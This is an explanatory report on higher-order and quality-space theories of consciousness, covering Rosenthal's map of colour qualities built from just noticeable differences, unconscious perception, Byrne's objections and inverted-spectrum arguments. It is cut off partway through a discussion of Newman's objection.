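# Higher-order self-monitoring as an account of how experience feels

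## What the feel of an experience is, and how self-monitoring might explain it

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious because the mind that has it also represents that state, or keeps track of it, in some way. John Locke anticipated the idea in 1689, when he described consciousness as a perception of what goes on in one's own mind. But Locke took all mental states to be conscious, so he didn't need a theory of what makes some of them conscious. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (Rosenthal, 2026) dates the sustained history of such theories from the work of the philosophers David Armstrong in 1968, David Rosenthal in 1986 and Peter Carruthers in 1996. Some theorists also hope to explain how an experience feels, by supposing that the mind registers its own responses to stimuli and how those responses resemble one another.

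Suppose someone looks in turn at three cards, one scarlet, one crimson and one blue. Each look has a *subjective quality*, which is how the experience feels to the person who has it. The scarlet and crimson looks feel alike, and the blue one feels quite different. It is hard to say much more about how they feel. Rosenthal (2023) points out in *Qualities and Consciousness* that people usually describe what it is like to see a colour by comparing it with other colours.

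A mental state is *phenomenally conscious* when there is something it is like to be in it. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* treats this as the basic sense of "conscious" in philosophy. For example, there is something it is like to smell a rose but nothing it is like to be a table. A state is *access-conscious* when its content is available for uses such as reasoning and decision-making. Philosophers dispute whether a state can feel like something without being access-conscious.

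The perception of the scarlet card is a *first-order state*, meaning that it represents the world, with a content like "scarlet there" (a pain, on many accounts, represents the body). A *higher-order representation* represents another mental state of the same person, with a content like "I am seeing scarlet". A *monitor* is any process, conscious or not, that registers a system's own responses. If a monitor had to be conscious to work, it would need a second monitor, which would need a third, and so on. Most higher-order theorists therefore take the higher-order state to be unconscious in ordinary perception.

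### The presence question and the character question

The philosopher Joseph Levine, in *Subjective Consciousness*, a review of Uriah Kriegel's book of that name, distinguishes the fact that seeing a ripe tomato feels like something from exactly what it feels like. Both need explaining. This report calls the first problem the *presence question*, which asks why looking at the scarlet card feels like anything when much of what the brain does feels like nothing. The second is the *character question*, which asks why it feels the way it does and not the way seeing blue does.

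A theorist can answer the presence question without answering the character question. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) describes the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's proposal that a system in the brain tags a sensory signal as a real perception when it is more than noise. Such a tag might determine whether seeing the scarlet card feels like anything. But the signals from the crimson card and the blue card would get the same tag, so the tag alone cannot explain why seeing them feels different.

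An account can also start from character, as Rosenthal's does. He explains colour qualities using a *quality space*, a map in which the distance between two points shows how easily the subject can tell the two stimuli apart. He uses a separate theory to explain when a quality is conscious. On his view, the quality of scarlet can occur in someone's visual system without that person feeling it, so the map alone does not answer the presence question. Many philosophers reject this division because they think there are no unfelt qualities. Rosenthal objects that this leaves them unable to say anything informative about qualities, and he points out that Ned Block, who holds such a view, admits he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. The objection is fair, but it does not show that Block is wrong, since some things may not be definable.

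### Perception without awareness

The main motive for higher-order theories is the belief that most kinds of mental state can be conscious or unconscious. Almost everyone now accepts this for beliefs and desires, but perception is a harder case. Armstrong's example was a driver who "comes to" after miles of daydreaming. The driver must have seen the bends and the other cars to avoid crashing. The example is weak on its own, since the driver may have seen the road consciously and forgotten it at once.

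Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can still point to a stimulus there when asked to guess its location. Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show this (*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*), and Weiskrantz and colleagues named it blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes a series of experiments with DB, the patient they made famous. He moved his eyes only loosely towards the place where a light had flashed, but did much better when he reached for it with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O, or a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance, and he improved as the figures grew larger.

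Something similar happens with colour in people whose brains are intact. Rosenthal cites experiments by Marcel in which a second stimulus masked a coloured one. Subjects reported not seeing the coloured stimulus, but guessed its colour with better than 80 per cent accuracy. A masked scarlet card can therefore affect the visual system differently from a masked blue one, even when the subject denies having seen either.

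Sceptics doubt that any of this is unconscious. Their chief worry is the *criterion problem*, which *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* sets out: a person who answers "not seen" may have had no experience of the stimulus, or may have had a faint one that fell short of their own standard for answering "seen". Signal detection theory, the statistical theory of such judgments, separates the two factors. In the simple version that *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* presents, sensitivity is

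$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the proportion of "seen" answers when a stimulus is present, $F$ the proportion when it is absent, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Take an easygoing observer with $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.50$. Then $d'$ is about $1 - 0 = 1$. Now take a cautious observer with $H = 0.16$ and $F = 0.023$, for whom $d'$ is about $-1 - (-2) = 1$. Their visual systems separate stimulus from noise equally well, yet the cautious observer denies seeing 84 per cent of the stimuli.

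The interpretation therefore depends on what researchers count as awareness. Some use an objective threshold, as *New methods, old questions* explains, and treat any $d'$ above zero as a sign of awareness. By that rule, DB was aware of the X all along. Others use a subjective threshold and rely on the person's own report, so they treat the same score as evidence of unconscious perception when the person reports no awareness. But a person's reports may change without a change in experience. In a survey at a consciousness conference, roughly two thirds of the researchers who responded thought that criterion shifts caused by rewarding particular answers leave conscious perception unchanged (*Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*). Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) also questioned whether blindsight is unconscious in *Seeing without Seeing?*,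 which reports tests of a patient known as GR. Two experiments reproduced the usual findings, but a third suggested that GR's ability to discriminate did not come from unconscious vision. Their alternative explanation was severely degraded conscious vision.

The case of the patient D.F. is harder to explain by caution about answering "seen". Damage to her temporal lobes destroyed her perception of shape but left her colour vision almost intact. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that she performs at chance when identifying the orientation of a broad line, yet almost normally when posting a letter through a slot of similar shape set at a random angle. Caution can lower the number of "seen" answers, but it should not reduce a person's judgments of orientation to chance. So visual information seems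 to guide D.F.'s hand without reaching her judgment. It is natural to infer that this information also lacks all feel, but that remains an inference.

### Awareness of one's own states, and the first-order alternatives

If some perception is unconscious, something must distinguish an ordinary look at a scarlet card from a look at a masked one. An obvious candidate is that the ordinary viewer is aware of seeing scarlet. Higher-order theorists generalise this into the *transitivity principle*, which says that a mental state is conscious only if the person in that state is somehow aware of being in it. Rosenthal regards the principle as a common-sense way to specify, before any theorising starts, what a theory has to explain.

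Being aware of a mental state is not always enough to make it conscious. If a trusted friend tells me that I am jealous, I become aware of my jealousy, but it may remain unconscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal therefore require that the awareness seem direct to the person who has it, so that the person notices no inference or observation behind it. They also require that people be aware of *themselves* as being in the state, since awareness of somebody else's pain would not make that pain conscious.

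In 2001, William Lycan connected the principle to representation with an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out. He reasoned that being aware of a state means having it as the object of one's awareness, and that a mind can have something as its object only by representing it. He concluded that a conscious state is one that another of the subject's states represents. Lycan later gave up the argument, and in 2014 he and Sauret proposed that attention makes people aware of their states by selecting them, without representing them.

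Daniel Stoljar objects to an earlier step in the argument. On his analysis, a state is phenomenally conscious if part of the state's nature is that the subject feels some way in virtue of being in it. The analysis doesn't require the subject to be aware of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that unconscious anxiety can change someone's mood and so make them feel some way. This reply looks weak, because anxiety that merely causes a change of mood does not have that feeling as part of its nature, as Stoljar's analysis requires. The principle that we are aware of our conscious states has also lost support among proponents of theories closely related to higher-order theory, who can posit a monitor without claiming that common sense implies one. Richard Brown holds that there can be conscious states of which the subject is not aware, and Lau does not endorse the principle either.

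First-order theorists try to explain how experience feels without a monitor. They hold that the look of scarlet consists in a finely detailed representation of scarlet that is suitably placed to guide thought and action. This explains why subjective quality is so hard to put into words, since people can tell apart many more shades of red than they have concepts for. Blindsight and D.F. are harder for the view to explain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three possible responses.

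Fred Dretske denies that the unconscious states are perceptions. He thinks they lack the fine grain and richness of real perception and are closer to unconscious beliefs. This view fits a patient who guesses between X and O better than it fits D.F., whose grip adjusts to the size of blocks she cannot tell apart by looking.

Robert Kirk accepts that some perceptions are unconscious. He holds that conscious perceptions are available to belief and thought, while unconscious ones are available to the control of movement. Michael Tye's similar requirement, that a conscious content be "poised" to affect beliefs and desires, accounts well for the case of D.F. A higher-order theorist will ask why availability to thought should make a perception feel like anything, but the same question applies equally to a theory of monitoring.

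The remaining option is to insist that blindsight does feel like something and that the patient merely lacks access to the feeling. Block has defended a version of this view. It preserves the first-order account, but it implies that people can have experiences they are unaware of, and most people are unwilling to accept that.

### From the scarlet card to the look of scarlet

The proposal that self-monitoring explains subjective quality joins a claim about responses to a claim about awareness. It has four links:

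1. The scarlet card causes a *response pattern*, which is the activity it produces across the units of the visual system, or the reactions it sets off.
2. This pattern has a place among the patterns that other stimuli cause, close to the one for crimson and far from the one for blue.
3. A monitor registers that place.
4. The registering is the feel of scarlet, or produces it.

Rosenthal comes close to asserting the whole chain. In his 2023 account, a person is aware of a perceptual state "in respect of its relative location" in the quality space. If he is right, seeing the card feels like something because the monitor registers the response, and it feels like scarlet because the same act of monitoring registers the response's location in that space.

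People disagree about every step in this explanation. They disagree about whether the response that the monitor has to register is activity in the sensory system or something the organism does about the stimulus, such as a bodily reaction. They also disagree about whether an experience's place in a map of similarities is enough to determine how it feels. A complete list of what scarlet resembles, and how closely, might determine how scarlet feels, or two people might share the same map and scarlet might still feel different to them.

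The monitor is the most disputed part of the account. It might be an inner sense, a thought, or a part of the state it registers. In each case, theorists have to explain how a brain could learn the pattern of its own responses. A monitor that is distinct from the response could also misrepresent it. If the visual system responds to scarlet while the monitor registers blue, theorists have to decide which of the two the person feels. They also have to decide what, if anything, the person feels when the monitor registers a response that never occurred. Experimenters face the related problem of changing the monitoring without changing the response.

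The monitoring also has to be of a particular kind. Rosenthal distinguishes the awareness he has in mind from *metacognition*, the assessment of one's own mental states, and gives the example of someone who stops thinking about a problem and later finds that the answer has come to mind. He argues that unconscious thinking must have produced the answer, and that something must have monitored its steps for relevance. Those steps had no feel, so a defender of the chain has to specify what is special about the monitoring that occurs when someone looks at a scarlet card.

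The link from registering to feel raises a different kind of difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as the puzzle of how an unconscious perception of red could "light up" merely because its owner comes to think that he or she is having it. Rosenthal answers that for a perception to be lit up just is for it to seem to the subject that he or she is perceiving, and that there is nothing further to explain. Those who find this too quick are pointing to the *explanatory gap*, the lack of any account of why a given physical or functional process should feel as it does. A defender who claims that registering *produces* the feel should explain how, while one who claims that registering *is* the feel should instead give a reason to believe that they are the same thing.

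## How responses to different stimuli form a map of similarities

Philosophers mapped colour qualities by their similarities well before the current theories of self-monitoring. Wilfrid Sellars used the idea in 1956, W. V. Quine also described spaces of qualities, and Austen Clark developed a detailed version in 1993 and 2000. David Rosenthal's quality-space theory belongs to this line. Clark builds the map from how similar the qualities are to one another, and wants an account that will "mention no stimuli". Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, instead builds it from the stimuli that a person can tell apart. He distrusts introspective comparisons because nobody can check them independently. An experimenter can control which card a subject looks at, but not which quality the card produces in her.

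### From telling stimuli apart to a map

The construction begins by testing whether a subject can tell apart two red cards that differ slightly in physical colour. If she can, but could not if they were physically any closer, the cards are one *just noticeable difference* (JND) apart. Answers vary from trial to trial, so experimenters count her as telling the cards apart if she indicates a difference on a fixed share of trials, sometimes 50 per cent and sometimes more.

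The experimenter then repeats the search from the second card, varying the stimulus in each physical direction to find the next just-noticeable difference (JND). Eventually some variation makes the stimulus imperceptible, which marks an edge of the map. The map for colour has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness.

Similarity is the inverse of discriminability, and Rosenthal measures it by the number of just noticeable differences (JNDs) between two stimuli. Testing colors directly against each other can't show whether scarlet is further from blue or from green, because someone with normal vision never confuses scarlet with either and would score perfectly on both pairs. Counting the JNDs between scarlet and each of the other colors shows which is further away. To use hypothetical figures, if scarlet is 6 JNDs from crimson and 60 from blue, it is ten times closer to crimson than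 to blue.

So far the map contains only stimuli. Rosenthal extends it to the mind by arguing that a person can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities in her. A map of the stimuli she can discriminate is therefore also a map of those qualities. The mental quality of scarlet is whatever property of her visual states lets her tell scarlet from shades barely distinguishable from it, and the place of scarlet in the map identifies that property.

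The map shows the qualities a person can experience, but it does not predict which one will occur on a given occasion. A grey banana, for example, can look yellow to someone who remembers bananas as yellow. The method also separates the senses. A colour and a tone remain easy to tell apart however an experimenter adjusts them, so no sight is one JND away from a sound. A chain of JNDs that starts from scarlet can therefore reach blue but never middle C.

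### Why the definition does not go in a circle

The everyday description of scarlet as like crimson and unlike blue would be circular as a definition, because the look of crimson also needs explaining, and the natural way to explain it is by comparison with scarlet. Rosenthal avoids this circularity by defining colour experiences only in terms of physical stimuli and the subject's responses to them. A colour-blind experimenter with a light meter and a record of the subject's answers could therefore draw the whole map without knowing what any of the colours look like.

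Rosenthal also wants the definition to be local. He argues that if similarity came first, each quality would depend on its relations to every other quality in the space. On his method, scarlet depends only on its nearest neighbours. But Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, describe the theory as holistic. On their reading, a visual state represents red because its place in the space of mental qualities corresponds to red's place in the space of perceptible colours. They contrast this with theories on which a state represents red simply by tracking it, which would allow a creature to perceive only one colour.

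Scarlet and blue are each barely distinguishable from their neighbouring colours, so the local definition separates them only by naming the stimuli. A monitor inside the brain has access to the stimuli only through the responses. To register that a response is the one for scarlet, it probably needs much more of the map than the immediate neighbourhood.

A less serious technical problem, shown by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is that one sample can be a just noticeable difference (JND) from a second without the second being a JND from the first. Rosenthal thinks any very fine measurement produces this sort of irregularity, and he represents qualities by tiny regions, which may overlap, instead of points. Regions also let him record how precise a quality is, since a shade seen slightly to the side of the centre of vision produces a less precise quality than the same shade seen straight on.

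A quality is harder to place on the map when a person has experienced nothing close to it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a woman called Mary has seen only black, white and grey, and then sees something red for the first time. That red is more than one just noticeable difference (JND) from anything she has seen. Rosenthal replies that a path of stimuli with gradually increasing saturation leads from grey to red, and that Mary's visual system would let her tell some of these stimuli apart even though she has never seen them. These *potential* JNDs fix red's place on the map and distinguish it from a green that is the same number of steps from grey, because a different path leads to that green. This seems right, but it makes the map harder to test, because the map then depends on what Mary's brain could do as well as on what she has done.

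It is also unclear whether counting just noticeable differences (JNDs) captures the resemblances that people notice between very different colours. Researchers often collect judgments of similarity and use *multidimensional scaling*, a statistical method that arranges items so that the distances between them fit the judgments. Rosenthal accepts this as a practical shortcut, but he thinks the judgments are too impressionistic to be the basis of a theory and holds that the only measure of similarity is the number of JNDs. If the two methods disagreed about whether purple is closer to red or to blue, he would rely on the JND count, though someone who wants to know why purple *looks* more like one of them might reasonably prefer the judgments.

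### Qualities that nobody feels

The map can be constructed even if the subject is not conscious of the qualities. Her responses can indicate a difference when she guesses correctly after being forced to choose, or through *priming*, in which one stimulus affects her response to a later one. Rosenthal therefore allows for unfelt qualities, and he cites several experiments besides Marcel's in support.

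In one study, Liam Norman and colleagues used a second stimulus to mask a coloured one, so that subjects saw only the mask. The unseen stimulus primed responses to the mask when the two matched in surface colour, but not when they matched only in the light they reflected, so the effect is less likely to be a simple reaction to wavelength. Arnaud Beauny and colleagues flashed images for less than a thousandth of a second. At some durations, subjects could detect an image but not say what it was, yet they identified it well above chance when forced to choose.

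Diana Raffman's experiment avoids the problem that subjects might have glimpsed the stimuli, because it showed them pairs of colour patches in plain view. Some pairs were identical, and others differed by less than subjects could consciously notice. Whenever subjects judged a pair to be the same, a disk appeared and they adjusted its hue to match the pair. As the wavelengths of the patches increased over the series, the disk settings shifted with them more or less systematically, even though subjects had called the patches in each pair the same. Rosenthal infers that a conscious quality can have an unconscious aspect. But the criterion problem applies here too, because a subject might feel a very slight difference and still think it too small to count as "different".

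Someone who thinks that all qualities are felt could accept these results and attribute the unconscious discriminations to neural processing that involves no qualities. Rosenthal answers that if such processing were enough in the unconscious cases, it would be enough in the conscious ones too, and felt qualities would do nothing. That does not quite follow, because the brain may use different processes for different tasks, as D.F.'s skill at posting letters suggests. The felt quality could matter for judging a colour even if it played no part in priming.

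If Rosenthal is right, two qualities can have different positions on the map without feeling different. According to his separate theory of consciousness, a person feels a quality when they have a suitable thought about being in the state that has it.

### A map from four neurons

Discrimination tests show what a person can tell apart without showing how her brain does it. To see how response patterns could carry the same map, take an invented visual system with only four neurons. The numbers are how strongly each neuron responds to a card:

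| Card | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimson | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Each row is a response pattern, and it can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with four dimensions. The distance between two patterns $x$ and $y$ is then the ordinary straight-line distance,

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}(x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

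The distance between scarlet and crimson is $\sqrt{2^2+(-2)^2} = \sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. The distance between scarlet and blue is $\sqrt{8^2+4^2+(-4)^2+(-8)^2} = \sqrt{160}$, or about 12.6, and the distance between crimson and blue is $\sqrt{152}$, or about 12.3.

These three distances are enough to draw a map on paper. Scarlet goes at $(0, 0)$ and crimson 2.8 units to its right, at $(2.8, 0)$. Blue must lie 12.6 units from scarlet and 12.3 from crimson, which puts it at $(2.8, 12.3)$, directly above crimson. A point the same distance below crimson would work equally well, since distances do not fix which way up the map goes. The result is a long thin triangle with the two reds close together at one end. With more colours the map may need more dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

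How well an observer can tell two stimuli apart depends on both the distance between the neural responses and their noise. If each neuron's response varies independently from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2, an ideal observer of the four neurons has a sensitivity, $d'$, equal to the distance divided by 2. For scarlet and crimson, $d'$ is about 1.4, so an unbiased observer who sees one of the two cards will name it correctly about 76 per cent of the time. For scarlet and blue, $d'$ is about 6.3, and mistakes almost never happen. The straight-line distance can be a poor guide to discrimination if some neurons are noisier than others or if their noise is correlated, so the mean responses alone do not determine what the animal can tell apart.

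### Sparse codes, smooth codes and the mantis shrimp

The invented code has two properties that human sensory cortex also has to some degree. It is *sparse*, because each card activates only some of the neurons, which gives each stimulus something like an address among them. It is also *smooth*, because similar stimuli produce overlapping patterns, so two addresses being close together suggests that the stimuli are similar.

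A code can be sparse without being smooth. Suppose scarlet activated only the first neuron, crimson only the second and blue only the third, each at a strength of 10. Every pair of patterns would then be $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1, apart, and the map would be an equilateral triangle. The animal could distinguish all three cards, but its responses would not make scarlet more like crimson than like blue.

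The mantis shrimp may have a colour code of roughly this kind. It has 12 types of colour receptor, while most animals have two to four, but according to *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* it most likely does not build the full colour space that 12 receptors would allow. Its colour discrimination is also coarse. In *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, Wang and Marshall (2025) cite earlier tests in which the animals could only tell wavelengths apart if they differed by 15 to 25 nanometres, compared with 1 to 8 for humans. This may be because the shrimp sorts colours into bins according to which receptor channel is most active. However, noise in a smooth code can also make discrimination coarse, so these results do not prove that the shrimp uses bins.

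Wang and Marshall tested whether binning alone could explain mantis shrimps' colour vision. They trained the animals to take food from a coloured cable tie rather than two grey ones, then repeated the choice under light of the same colour as the target. Under green light, grey and green ties both reflect mostly green, so a system that used only bins should confuse them. Eight animals trained on green still chose correctly on about 76 per cent of trials under green light, and eight trained on red did so on about 74 per cent under red light, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Four animals trained on blue chose correctly on only 40 per cent of trials under blue light, which was not reliably better than chance, possibly because the blue and grey ties contrasted too little.

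The samples were small, and the researchers kept only 20 of the 69 animals they trained. Even so, the green and red results suggest that the shrimp also compares the signals of different receptors, which Wang and Marshall call a hybrid system. *Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) had already reported a parallel between how mantis shrimps and primates decode colour. So the mantis shrimp is at best a partial example of a code that lacks smoothness.

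A creature that used only bins would raise a problem for Rosenthal's method. An experimenter working along the spectrum would find one JND at each boundary between bins, and would place red one step from orange and several steps from green. But if each bin had its own neuron, red would be no closer to orange than to green in the creature's responses, so the order in the map would come from the experimenter's stimuli. For a theory in which a monitor registers the brain's responses, the smoothness of those responses therefore matters as much as the animal's performance.

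### Looking for the map in the brain

Researchers can look for such patterns in real visual systems. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* describes an experiment that imaged activity in areas V1, V2 and V4 of monkeys' visual cortex while the animals viewed eight hues. The researchers used a computer classifier to predict from each image of this activity which hue the monkey had seen. Its accuracy was above the chance rate of 12.5 per cent in every area of every monkey, and was higher for V4 than for V1.

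That shows that the patterns differ, but they would also differ in the equal-sided triangle. Evidence for a map has to show that similar colours produce similar patterns. Hajonides, Nobre and colleagues come closer to showing this in *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*. They decoded colour from electrical activity at the human scalp and found that the decoding conformed to a *parametric* colour space, in which colours vary continuously rather than just having separate labels.

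A space that fits the neural data may differ from the similarities a person perceives. A researcher could test this by measuring both in the same people and checking whether the distances agree. In the invented example, scarlet and crimson are closest together in the neural space, followed by crimson and blue, then scarlet and blue. If a subject's discriminations or similarity judgments gave a different order, those four neurons could not be the basis of her map. Agreement would make them a candidate, but several brain areas might share the same geometry, including some whose activity she never feels.

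### Byrne's objection that there are no such qualities

In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, the philosopher Alex Byrne doubts that the map contains any mental qualities. For Rosenthal, the mental quality of red is a property of a visual state, distinct from the red of a tomato, and people can notice it by introspection. Byrne argues that if it were that easy to notice, people would have a word for it. Rosenthal claims that they do, because "red" means one thing when applied to tomatoes and another when applied to experiences. Byrne denies that the word has the second meaning, and concludes that there are no mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives them.

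Byrne's linguistic case is strong. Hardly anyone but philosophers speaks of a "red experience", and he treats the phrase as an idiom like "red tape", in which nobody looks for a special sense of "red". People do call afterimages red, but they seem to be describing a patch that appears to hover on the wall, not their experience of it. They can also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato, which would sound odd if "red" meant something different for afterimages than for tomatoes.

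The inference from the word to the quality is much weaker. Rosenthal's account requires people to be aware of their visual states in some way, but they may not need a separate name for what they are aware of. Berger and Brown suggest that the relevant thought has a content like "I am aware of perceptible red in a distinctively visual way". Here "red" has its ordinary meaning, and the thought is still about a visual state. Rosenthal likewise describes a mental quality by the physical property it enables someone to pick out. So people could have mental qualities, and easily be aware of them, even if "red" only ever named the colour of things like tomatoes.

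Byrne also mentions a puzzle about someone who sees a red marble beside a green one. Her visual state would have to be both mentally red and mentally green, although those qualities are supposed to be as unlike as red and green. Rosenthal can appeal to mental qualities of *location*, which he also maps with JNDs. Clark rejects such qualities because a tone can sound the same from a different place, but Rosenthal replies that this only shows location to be separate from pitch and loudness. Location partly solves the puzzle, but a state with the qualities red, green, left and right could be a perception of red on the left or of red on the right, so something must also tie each colour to its place.

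Byrne would drop Rosenthal's mental qualities but keep three of his ideas: a perceptual state is conscious because the person is conscious of something, what she is conscious of includes qualities, and those qualities can exist when nobody is conscious of them. The red of a tomato fits all three, since the tomato stays red in a closed refrigerator. Byrne ends with a first-order theory that Dretske once held, according to which seeing a tomato feels as it does because the viewer is conscious of its colour. On this theory all perception is conscious, so Byrne has to explain away the evidence for unconscious perception. He suggests that a masked stimulus may help later processing without the person perceiving its colour, and that some subjects may have experiences they fail to notice or remember.

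The best reply to Byrne starts from our ability to tell stimuli apart. The scarlet and blue cards differ just as much in front of someone who is asleep, so their difference alone can't explain how a waking viewer tells them apart. Something in her must differ too. A first-order theorist can agree and say that her states differ in what they represent. Jacob Berger made a similar proposal in 2018, and Rosenthal answered that representational properties are mental qualities if they differ from one another in the same ways as the stimuli.

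That defends the existence of the map, but it does not show that people are aware of the states in it. The four invented neurons distinguish scarlet from blue whether or not anything registers their activity. Byrne can accept that viewers have such states and still maintain that the colours of the cards are the only qualities they are aware of. A defender of self-monitoring needs a further reason to think that viewers are also aware of their own responses.

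## Whether a place in the map settles how something feels

Even if people are aware of their own responses, a monitor that registers a response's place in the map registers only relations. Those relations are enough to settle how an experience feels only if a strong claim is true, namely that all the relations of similarity among a person's experiences completely determine how each one feels. Philosophers call views of this kind *structuralism*. In Infobae's report on recent research, *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), the philosopher Holger Lyre says that each experience depends on all the others.

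The claim is false if two people could share a map while the scarlet card felt different to each of them. They might have the same qualities in swapped places, or one of them might have different qualities arranged in the same pattern. An argument that rules out the first possibility may not rule out the second.

### Exchanging the colours

The exchange is the older idea, dating back to Locke. Byrne (2025), in *Inverted Qualia*, describes the usual version of this *inverted spectrum*, in which ripe tomatoes give someone the visual experience that grass gives other people, and grass gives her the one that tomatoes give them. Her parents taught her the word "red" by pointing at things like tomatoes, so she uses it as everyone else does. If nothing else she says or does reveals the exchange, her map is the same as other people's even though her experiences differ.

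Whether anything gives it away depends on the shape of the map. Let $\pi$ stand for an exchange, so that the card of colour $x$ now produces the quality that $\pi(x)$ used to produce. The exchange leaves every distance unchanged only if

$$d(\pi(x),\pi(y)) = d(x,y)$$

for every pair of colours. Suppose that in the four-neuron example scarlet and crimson had both been 12.5 units from blue. Exchanging them would then have changed nothing, just as flipping a triangle with two equal sides leaves it looking the same. But scarlet is 12.6 units from blue and crimson 12.3. Someone with the two reds exchanged would therefore find the scarlet card slightly closer to blue than the crimson card, and everyone else would find the opposite.

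The difference is tiny. If one just noticeable difference (JND) corresponds to a distance of 2, and the intermediate shades lie on straight lines, scarlet is about 6.3 JNDs from blue and crimson about 6.2. An experimenter who counted whole steps would miss it. Philosophers still call such an exchange detectable because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explains, they mean detectable in principle. The differences in behaviour might be extremely subtle, so an asymmetry can prove that an inversion would affect behaviour without giving anyone a practical way to detect the effect.

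Smooth codes matter here too. If each card activated its own neuron, all three distances would be 14.1, and any of the five possible rearrangements of the three colours would go unnoticed.

### How lopsided human colour space is

According to the same notes, Bernard Harrison was the first to object that the real colour map may be too asymmetrical for an undetectable inversion. Yellow, for instance, is much lighter than red. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* traces this to the visual system's light–dark response, which peaks in the middle of the spectrum, where yellow lies. People can also perceive more differences between red and blue than between yellow and green, though this may follow from yellow's weaker chromatic content. An undetectable inversion also has to map *unique hues* to unique hues. These are the red, green, yellow and blue with no tinge of any other colour, unlike orange,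 which looks both reddish and yellowish.

One can work out roughly which exchanges of hues would go undetected. The four unique hues can sit at the corners of a square, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue, because no ordinary colour looks both reddish and greenish or both yellowish and bluish. The square can be rotated or flipped in seven ways that move hues but keep opposites opposite. Yellow and blue differ greatly in lightness, while red and green do not, so any exchange that puts yellow where red or green was would be detectable. Exchanging only red and green might still go undetected. Exchanging yellow and blue would turn the lightest hue into the darkest, so it could go undetected only if black and white were exchanged too. Exchanging all three pairs together could also go undetected.

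In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed that the most literal version of Locke's idea, which reverses the order of the rainbow, would not work. He thought that these three candidates might, depending on whether certain colour categories matter. Pink is an awkward case for the red–green exchange, because the inverted person would experience light green where other people experience pink. *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"*, an Oxford University Press textbook essay, points out that pink is a distinct colour with special properties, while light green is not. The other two candidates exchange black and white. Justin Broackes argues in *Black and White and the Inverted Spectrum* (2007) that this is hard to make coherent, since black and white are connected in different ways with illumination, shadow and visibility. For example, it is hard to imagine someone to whom a room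 looks brighter as the lamps go out, but who finds it harder to see the furniture.

*Explaining Colour Phenomenology* suggests that there are enough asymmetries to rule out every systematic inversion. That is plausible, but the case against the red–green exchange is weaker than the rest, because pink's special status might come partly from how people name colours. *On the Coherence of Inversion* warns against trying to prove that undetectable inversion is impossible. It argues that one such proof proves too much, and that even people attracted to functionalism, the view that causal roles make mental states what they are, might rightly stay agnostic.

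### Different qualities in the same pattern

The corners of a triangle with sides of 2.8, 12.3 and 12.6 cannot be swapped without detection, but different qualities could occupy them. Another person's three cards might produce qualities that nobody else has ever had but that resemble one another in the same proportions. According to Palmer's *isomorphism constraint*, behaviour can reveal the relations among a person's experiences, but cannot distinguish between two sets of experiences that have the same relations. Palmer concluded that objective knowledge of another person's experience appears impossible. He saw more promise in altering the biology of a single person, who could presumably compare how colours looked before and after.

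Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, builds a similar limit into his definitions. He uses "qualia" for the aspects of experience that no reasonable method can identify across people, but he assumes that people can compare the relations between those aspects. He does not claim that the limit reveals anything deep about experience, since it might come from the way brains happen to work.

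Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, replies to Palmer that it is logically impossible for two different sets of experiences to have the same relations, because nobody can coherently specify such a case. This argument has some force, since one can describe an inverted person by saying that tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to others, but one cannot describe qualities that nobody else has in a similar way. However, a man who has been colour-blind from birth cannot specify the look of scarlet by pointing to an experience of his own, and people with typical colour vision still see scarlet. So being unable to specify a quality is weak evidence that it could not exist.

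Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, says that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations outside the colour space. Perhaps red feels as it does partly because of its links with warmth or alarm. Adding such links makes the pattern harder to duplicate, but a critic can still ask whether different qualities could fill the larger pattern. Ross (1999), in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience*, attacks an assumption Palmer shares with many structuralists, that how an experience feels depends only on what is inside the person. If it depends partly on the colour of the object she sees, two people looking at the same tomato may have to have experiences that feel the same, whatever symmetries their inner maps have. This would suit a first-order theorist like Byrne, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to explain feel by the monitoring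 of inner responses.

### Newman's objection and the creature with one quality

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all anyone knows about three things is that *some* relation among them has the pattern 2.8, 12.3 and 12.6. Now take a spoon, the moon and last Tuesday. Pair the spoon with scarlet, the moon with crimson and last Tuesday with blue, call the pairing $f$, and define a new "distance" by

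$$d^*(a,b) = d(f(a),f(b)).$$

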